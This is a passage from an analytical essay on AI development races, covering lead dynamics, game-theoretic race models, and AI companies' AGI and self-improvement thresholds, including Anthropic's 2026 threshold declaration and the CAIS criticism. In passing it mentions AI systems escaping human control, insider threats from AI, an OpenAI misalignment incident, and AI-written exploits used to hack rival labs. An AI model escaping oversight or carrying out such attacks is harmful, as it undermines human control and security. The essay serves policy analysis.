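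METR or another evaluator could also repeat its assessment every few months. If the pace rose from 2 to 3 and then to 5, after allowing for growth in staff and all kinds of computing, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. A pace that stayed near 2 would suggest that the feedback is useful but too weak to sustain acceleration. The tests would have to get harder, since current models are approaching the maximum score on many of them. They would also have to include work without clear answers, to show whether a narrow acceleration was becoming a broad one. Ord's proposed reports of how long each generation takes would show whether a faster pace came from larger improvements per generation or from more frequent generations.

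The companies already have much of this information and have commercial reasons to keep it secret. But an evaluator with full access could publish only the product of the three elasticities, with a margin of error. The public could then learn whether the feedback was above or below the threshold, while revealing very little to rivals about how to train a better model.

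## Whether the first to get there would keep its lead

If AI becomes good enough to keep speeding up its own development, some developer will reach that point first. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner expect the speed-up to turn a short lead into a huge one. Their arithmetic is right, but even a huge lead can be temporary.

### How a lead grows and closes

Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and each progresses ten times as fast once AI takes over its research. By the time the second reaches that point, the first has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old pace, roughly the time between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025), although the second is still only three months behind on the calendar.

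Now suppose both developers are heading for the same ceiling, sixty months of progress at the old pace beyond the start of the speed-up. The table counts progress from the start of the speed-up, in months at the old pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
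| 9 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The leader reaches the ceiling in month 6, and the rival catches up three months later. Without a ceiling, the gap would stay at thirty months of progress as long as both developers kept the new pace, and it would grow if the pace kept rising.

The leader does better in this example because the speed-up begins all at once. In practice, the rival would probably have a lot of help from AI before it reached the same point. If that help made its research five times as fast, the rival would make the remaining three months of progress in 18 days, and the leader would gain only six months of progress in that time.

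### What the leader could do in the window

A temporary lead can still settle the contest if the leader uses it to stop everyone else. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, challenges people who favour a race to explain how. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year or two before China, which then declares an emergency and starts racing too, since it now knows that AGI is possible. "Then what?" Branwen considers several possible answers:

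- The United States could use its AI to hack and disable Chinese AI projects.
- It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China.
- It could buy China off by sharing or licensing the technology.
- It could do nothing, and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent before China's own AGI arrives.

The first two are acts of aggression that a government might well refuse to carry out, and the last two leave China still competing. Branwen argues that asking the AGIs for a better idea is not a plan if the government has already rejected every workable idea.

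Branwen's historical comparison is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. Von Neumann wanted to attack Moscow before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb. An attack might have preserved the monopoly, but Branwen thinks it was never going to happen. In 1946 the United States instead proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. In 1948 Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin despite the monopoly. Spies had passed Moscow the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. The United States had crossed a threshold on an exact date, but this did not end its contest with the Soviet Union or let it keep the bomb to itself.

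AI could turn out differently from the atomic bomb, because AI systems may be able to design better AI systems. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947, whereas a leader in AI could run millions of copies of its system. The leader might also find ways to disarm a rival without killing many people, which a government would be more willing to use. But China has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and the Soviet Union had none before 1949, so a leader in AI would need a larger advantage than the United States had then.

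*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, examines these options more closely. Its author, Mateusz, points out that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s either, or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when North Korea was close to having a nuclear bomb. The United States was also far richer and better armed than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but this did not give it control of those countries.

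Hacking looks more plausible than war, but Mateusz doubts it would work for long. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years to prepare, and much of the work was gathering intelligence about the target. China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran and would be expecting an attack.

The technical half of such an attack has become much cheaper since Mateusz wrote in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. But anyone can download GLM-5.3, so the leader would not be the only one with cheap attacks.

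Dario Amodei's proposal, which Mateusz also discusses, is for a coalition of democracies to keep advanced chips from its adversaries, use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to every country that joins. The plan requires no attack, and the adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer. This could work with a lead of many years, but a coalition could hardly recruit most of the world in three months.

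### What shortens a lead and what extends it

Theft is the fastest way to catch up, because a rival that copies a finished model gets the results of the research without doing any of it. This is a realistic danger, given Christiano's account of recent intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Rivals can also use distillation, training their own model on a better model's answers. Published ideas help everyone catch up, and so does knowing that something can be done.

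In their December essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capabilities into two kinds. Some come from Chinese chips, researchers and data. Others come from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help American models give Chinese researchers. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A follower that mostly copied would have less to copy and would slow down too, but one with strong research of its own would keep advancing.

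Prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

Computing power is probably the leader's best protection, because it is much harder to copy than a model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A rival that stole the leader's model but had only a tenth of its chips could run only a tenth as many copies, and test far fewer of the ideas those copies produced. It would catch up at first, then start to fall behind again. Followers can partly make up for this by using their chips more efficiently, as DeepSeek did when it came close to OpenAI's results on some tests with a fraction of the computing power.

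RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that America's real advantage is its total computing power rather than its models' scores. It forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but they did not, at least by Epoch AI's measure.

Work that AI can't speed up can both help and hurt the leader's rivals. In three months, the leader in the example does thirty months' worth of software research but only three months' worth of construction, so its rivals have time to respond before it can turn better AI into new weapons. But slow construction also keeps a rival that is short of chips from quickly building factories to make them.

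Secrecy extends a lead because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. However, the developer earns no revenue from its best model while keeping it secret. Sabotage could also extend a lead, but followers can sabotage the leader too.

### How far apart developers are now

Most published figures compare Chinese models with American ones, or open models with closed ones. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. Epoch AI measures models with its capabilities index and a separate version for cyber skills, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests.

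| Comparison | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones | From January 2026, as of May | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open model behind closed ones, cyber skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Best open model behind closed ones, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

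AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so followers seem to have narrowed it in cyber skills by the summer, though it may since have partly reopened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. Two months later, 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) cited an index from the company Artificial Analysis on which the best American model scores 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, or 28 percent lower. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth in the world before Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests, and it now ranks twelfth.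 祁 suspects that recursive self-improvement is helping American companies extend their lead, but a change of tests can't establish that.

Public tests probably make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, finds that open models trail by almost twice as much on tests with private questions as on public ones. Part of this difference may be spurious, because the private testers often ran open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse. Published figures also leave out the stronger models that leading companies have not released.

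A lag measured in months can understate how much a gap in ability has widened. Suppose American developers double their pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has, while Chinese developers start seven months behind and continue at the old pace. After a year, the Americans have made 24 months' worth of old-pace progress and the Chinese 12, so the gap has grown from 7 months' worth to 19. But the calendar lag has grown only to nine and a half months, because the Americans passed the Chinese developers' year-end level two and a half months into the year.

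The leading companies are much closer to one another than the two countries are. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best models from OpenAI and Google both score 62, three points behind Anthropic's. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out 30 days apart in the summer, according to the dates in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. If one of these companies sped up tenfold a month before the next, it would make ten months of progress in that month, but would have only that month to use its advantage.

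### A model of teams that race

When rivals are this close, each can gain by cutting corners on safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) modelled how much safety they would give up.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team's payoff depends on the result:

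- 1 if it wins and its AI works.
- 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI works.
- 0 if there is a disaster.

The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

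*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with *μ*, because a team gains little by skipping precautions when capability varies widely.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

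| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In these examples, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capability. When teams know everyone's capability and enmity is 1, the leader takes as many precautions as it can while still beating a runner-up that takes none. If it is ahead by 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

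The result about knowledge rests on the strong assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relax that assumption. They find that races are usually less dangerous when a small lead is less decisive, and that learning about rivals can reduce risk as well as increase it. Competitors have less reason to cut corners on safety if they learn they are far apart, and more if they learn they are close. On current figures, better information might therefore make the race between countries safer but the one between American companies more dangerous.

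*Racing to the precipice* also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a follower's might too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, a weak or only moderately hostile follower avoids risky technology until it has caught up, but a capable and very hostile one may take the risk earlier.

Enmity (*e*) depends partly on how long the winner's prize lasts. If the runner-up can catch up within months, a rival's success does it little harm, and *e* is low. In a race between five teams, none of which knows any team's capability, halving *e* cuts the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 20 percent. Teams that wrongly believe the race has a finishing line would therefore take much larger risks than the real prize justifies.

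### Grace's argument that racing can be a selfish mistake

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can choose how carefully to build, but not whether to build. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts adds the option of not building in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), and argues that even a purely selfish player may do better to hold back.

Each of two players can build or refrain. If neither builds, both get 0. A player spends 1 unit to build, and one who builds alone takes 10 from the other. If either builds, there may be a disaster, in which both lose 10 and nobody takes anything. Grace worked out the payoffs for disaster chances of 0, 50 and 100 percent, and the same rules give the figures for 20 percent.

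| Chance of disaster | Build alone | Build when the other does too | Refrain while the other builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| 20% | +5 | −3 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

If the chance of takeover at full speed is 0 or 20 percent, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that people usually have in mind when they call AI an arms race. At 50 percent, roughly Christiano's estimate, each player does best by copying the other. At 100 percent, neither has any reason to build. With Grace's payoffs, the best strategy changes at 45 and 90 percent.

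The lower threshold depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, calculates that if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 10 percent. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put that chance at 10 percent or higher. The loss from coming second doesn't affect this threshold, which depends only on whether building alone is better than nobody building. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning far more highly.

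A temporary lead also makes racing less attractive. If a lone builder could take only 5 units from its rival before the rival caught up, building alone would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were below about 27 percent, instead of 45 percent.

Between the two thresholds, a player who expects the other to build should still build. An agreement not to build could hold without punishment, but each side would need good evidence that the other was keeping to it. Secret projects are therefore a serious problem for Grace's argument, even when neither side wants to race.

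Grace also considers a player whose rival is certain to race. In one of her examples, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival would use a victory somewhat worse than the player would. If the player puts all its effort into safety, it has no chance of winning, but the rival gets half the benefit of its work. This is still the player's best choice, because it would rather the rival won with safer AI than win with dangerous AI.

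Suppose AI built without safety work has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. A developer can race a rival, with an even chance of winning, or give up the race and work on safety, which would halve the risk from the rival's AI. Giving up is the better choice if the developer values the rival's success more than 80 percent as much as its own. An American company might value another American company's success that highly, but the US government is much less likely to see China's success that way.

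*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares developers to cities that each drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. Grace claims that nobody should assume speed is beneficial just because everyone is hurrying. She considers her models rough and says the results are sensitive to the numbers used.

Winning the race can also matter more to a developer than to the public. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace wrote that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, though it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who hope for fame or fortune. A company's owners can therefore have good selfish reasons to race even when everyone else, who faces the same danger without the reward, would be better off if they didn't.

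## How AI companies plan around the threshold

A company that wants to restrain itself in a race has to decide in advance when to start. "AGI" and "superintelligence" are too vague for that, so AI companies have used more definite thresholds, such as a probability, a profit figure or a rate of progress. In 2026, as AI took over more of its own development, the companies dropped or loosened several of these commitments.

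### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018 when OpenAI was a young nonprofit laboratory, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

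OpenAI's promise makes sense only for a company that doesn't much mind who builds AGI first. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. The trigger for the promise was well designed in one respect, because it relied on a forecast, so nobody would have to recognise AGI on the day it arrived.

But OpenAI would have had to make that forecast about a rival whose best models it probably couldn't see. It would also have had to judge the rival's values, and the rival had to be ahead. Today's leading American companies release comparable models about a month apart, so two of them could each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years without either having to stop competing. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because advocating safety while behind would not be enough, and this commitment gave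 the company a standing reason not to see itself as the runner-up.

OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, along with a cap on its shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The promise is missing from Altman's newer statement, *Our principles* (2026), published on 26 April. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he doesn't say how likely these periods are, when they would come or who would decide. OpenAI still had the old charter on its website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

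Altman seems to have changed his mind about whether the race to AGI should have a winner. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only remedy is to share the technology so widely that no one has the ring. A promise to stand aside for the winner has little purpose if no one is supposed to win, but it would still matter if one company pulled far ahead despite Altman's hopes. OpenAI now has no stated plan for that case.

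### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early backer, also attached financial consequences to reaching AGI. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, for years afterwards, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved.

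The charter's definition was too loose for a contract on that scale. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test. AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

That test was easier to apply than the charter's, but it measured profit rather than the ability to do most jobs. A popular chatbot that carried advertising might earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs, and a developer might earn nothing from a system that could do them if it kept the system for internal research. The test also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so the companies could still have argued about whether a system that had not yet earned them met the test.

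In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new method, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would end. So would Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that had already expired in 2030. Microsoft reduced what it stood to lose by extending its licence for OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

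OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft from a late one, so it was sensible to take the decision away from both. But independent judges still need a definition of AGI, and even people without billions of dollars at stake had already disagreed about whether OpenAI's o3 model was AGI.

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed, but on 27 April they announced new terms. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

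| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Selling direct access to OpenAI's models | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any company's cloud |

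The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI wanted customers on other clouds and both wanted predictable income. But they had tried to define the arrival of AGI by profit and then by expert opinion, and they finally chose a fixed date instead. A date works well for payments, because both sides only need to know how long they will last, but it is a poor safety rule because AI could become dangerous before 2030 if it improves faster than expected.

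### Dated goals for automated researchers

OpenAI also sets dates for its research goals. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme.

OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that it had met the first goal, an automated research intern. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), the company described the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported strong progress toward the second goal. The announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of misaligned behaviour by its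 AI. Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference on 29 September (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

The claim is believable on that description, because models from several companies can do long, well-specified tasks and the description leaves the choice of task to people. The description also does not require originality, so the claim is consistent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doing poorly in Epoch AI's test of invention a month later. But OpenAI set the goal, described what would satisfy it and announced that it had succeeded. "Legitimate AI researcher" is much harder to define than "intern", because choosing the problem is a large part of a researcher's job. Unless OpenAI publishes a test well before March 2028, outsiders will have little basis for disputing whatever it announces.

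Newer companies make self-improvement their whole purpose. Conitzer lists four, including Recursive, whose founders advertise "safe, self-improving superintelligence". He also mentions Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon resigned from Anthropic because, he wrote, both companies were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

### Self-improvement in the safety frameworks

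The same companies treat automated research as a danger in their safety frameworks, which set out what abilities would require stronger precautions. The table compares the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, as described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

| | What crosses the line | Who decides | What follows |
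|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | The same people | A halt to further development until OpenAI has worked out adequate safeguards |
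| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can replace any Google team that works on improving AI at similar cost | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Anthropic (2026) | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or has doubled the pace of progress | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports | More monitoring, security work and public reporting |

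All three companies use two kinds of threshold, one for what a model can do and one for how fast research is moving. Capability thresholds are easier to test before a release. Research-speed thresholds are closer to what people fear about an intelligence explosion, but they take time to measure. Suppose OpenAI's research ran at five times its 2024 pace and the company needed four months to confirm it. By then it would have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace. The test for a superhuman researcher is meant to give an earlier warning.

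The companies also set different thresholds for speed. Anthropic requires a doubling, OpenAI requires a fivefold increase, and Google DeepMind gives no number. If all three were accelerating equally, Anthropic could announce that it had crossed its threshold while OpenAI correctly reported that it was far from its own. Their announcements therefore can't establish which company reached self-improving AI first.

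OpenAI's plan is the strictest on paper because it includes a halt. But the company reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, provided it confirmed the risk, announced the change and stayed more protective than the rival. OpenAI also hopes to build a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Such a system need not be superhuman, but if OpenAI succeeded and kept improving it, the company would be heading for the point at which its own framework requires it to stop.

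Under each of these frameworks, the company has the final say on whether its AI is still below a danger threshold. By contrast, for six months OpenAI could not have ended its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI unless an independent panel agreed.

### How Anthropic gave up pausing alone

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a change that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, later criticized.

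Zinner explains that Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do itself from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The company explained its reasoning more fully in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic thinks slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who the front-runner is, without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-funded companies in several countries to take part, and Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier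 to hide than a missile silo.

By July, Anthropic's chief executive had signed a public request for a controlled slowdown. Siegler (2026), in *What if Anthropic is Right?*, defends the request against the suspicion that the company's warnings are purely self-serving. In October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it even if no other company did the same, but would take the other proposed steps only if the whole industry did.

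There is a good argument for promising to stop if others stop. In Grace's game, when the chance of disaster is around 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other, so a credible promise of this kind could help everyone stop. But a company gives up nothing until others agree to stop too. Every company can therefore make the promise sincerely while all of them keep developing AI, a problem that a unilateral pause doesn't have.

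Anthropic's objection to pausing alone also depends on how much the front-runner gains. If the lead brings a lasting prize, Anthropic could lose all its influence over how AI turns out by pausing for six months. If rivals can always catch up, so can Anthropic, and the pause would reduce its revenue and influence for a while. Anthropic's own writing supports both views. In the same essay, it argues that recursive self-improvement would not by itself immediately change industry, society or markets, since more intelligence can't bring elections forward or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. But according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, "closing the loop" of self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

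The two statements are compatible, because a company can lose its market long before anyone takes over the world. But a company that doesn't pause for commercial reasons has a weaker excuse for endangering other people than one that fears a reckless developer would win everything.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's new policy soon faced its first serious test. The automated-research threshold can be met in two ways. One is for a single model to become able to replace the company's entire research staff without costing much more, which Anthropic says its newest model does not seem close to doing. The other concerns the pace of progress, and it has several parts:

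- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline pace.
- That pace is double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

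Only the first half of the first part is a measurement. The rest requires judgements about why progress sped up, what would have happened without AI, or what will happen next. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus, filed over 15 days, and found that Anthropic had changed its account each time.

| Filed | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
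| 2 November | It had in fact missed such an acceleration in the past until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

In the last version, Anthropic explained that it had considered its "overall rate of progress" and the abilities it expected future models to have, and had not relied on observations of its current models. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The two judgements are consistent because the one in the safety document is about a single model, while the other is about where the company's research is heading.

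It was reasonable to let expectations count. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and a test score can rise only after the research behind it is finished. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking it had not. A company that waited for agreement might have developed several more models in the meantime.

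The disadvantage is that nobody outside the company can check its expectations. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also stopped METR from publishing some material, including its forecasts for future models. Anthropic could give METR dated forecasts now and let it report later on their accuracy. That would reveal little to competitors and discourage the company from adjusting its expectations to suit itself.

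The declaration had modest consequences, none of which requires Anthropic to slow down. Under its policy, the company is to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for threats from insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans new security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and internal testing meant to find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. It will publish its progress in risk reports, and says it is still "evaluating the implications".

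These measures are useful. Anthropic has warned investors that, as Claude speeds up its work, the company may lose visibility into processes that people could then find difficult to understand or control. The monitoring addresses that danger, but AI would do part of it. Conitzer is sceptical of human approval in such a setting. He asks whether a judge will ever grant bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and expects people to find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its successor is safe.

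Anthropic also had less reason to deny crossing the threshold than it would have had a year earlier. Under the old policy, it would have had to stop if it crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, which is a strong motive for finding the evidence inconclusive. Crossing a threshold is easier to admit when the main consequence is having to write reports. Companies may therefore give more honest warnings when the consequences are mild, but those warnings then have to persuade somebody else to act.

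Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the main public record was a document for investors. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that companies that sell shares must disclose the risks. Anthropic spent 93 of 335 pages on them, and they included the possibility that its models would develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Securities law may have led Anthropic to disclose the decision sooner than it would have under a voluntary policy alone, though news that a company's research is about to double in speed also gives investors a reason to buy.

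### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also say it has used its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

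In *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, describes a coalition whose members disagree on almost everything but see a danger in any company that comes to believe its own dominance serves "the greater good". The signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Anthony Aguirre, who expects AI itself to win any race. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The sale went ahead and raised over $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

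Such a broad coalition is evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but its members can't all want the same remedy. Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence, while Verdon would like more people to build it faster. Some other signatories run technology companies and may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic.

The charges differ in strength. Anthropic's documents support the first, since the company warns about self-improvement and plans its business around it. They also confirm that it weakened its pledges. "Quietly" is a little unfair to the policy, which is public and openly rules out following the industry recommendations alone, but it fits the way the November decision came out. On lobbying, Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB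 53, a far weaker bill. Self-protection would explain this, but so would a sincere belief that SB 1047 was badly written.

The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. They do not claim that OpenAI or Google would be safer, so someone could accept every accusation and still prefer that Anthropic stay ahead of both.

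In the document describing Claude's intended character, which Lansing quotes, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Even if powerful AI is coming regardless, a careful company that joins the race may make a disaster more likely. Suppose two careless companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A careful company, whose own AI would have only a 10 percent chance, joins them and is equally likely to win. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls from 20 percent to about 16.7 percent. But a third competitor also gives everyone more reason to hurry. If the tighter race raises each company's risk by a quarter, the overall risk is about 20.8 percent, which is higher than if the careful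 company had stayed out. With these numbers, joining lowers the overall risk only if it raises each company's risk by less than a fifth.

Nobody knows the real figures. Anthropic can argue that its safety research and warnings also help people who never use its models, which the sum above leaves out. Critics can answer that a company worth $1.5 trillion attracts money and talent to the race. The bet also depends on Anthropic staying more careful than its rivals under pressure, so its retreat from pausing matters even to people who accepted the original argument.

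### What would end a pause

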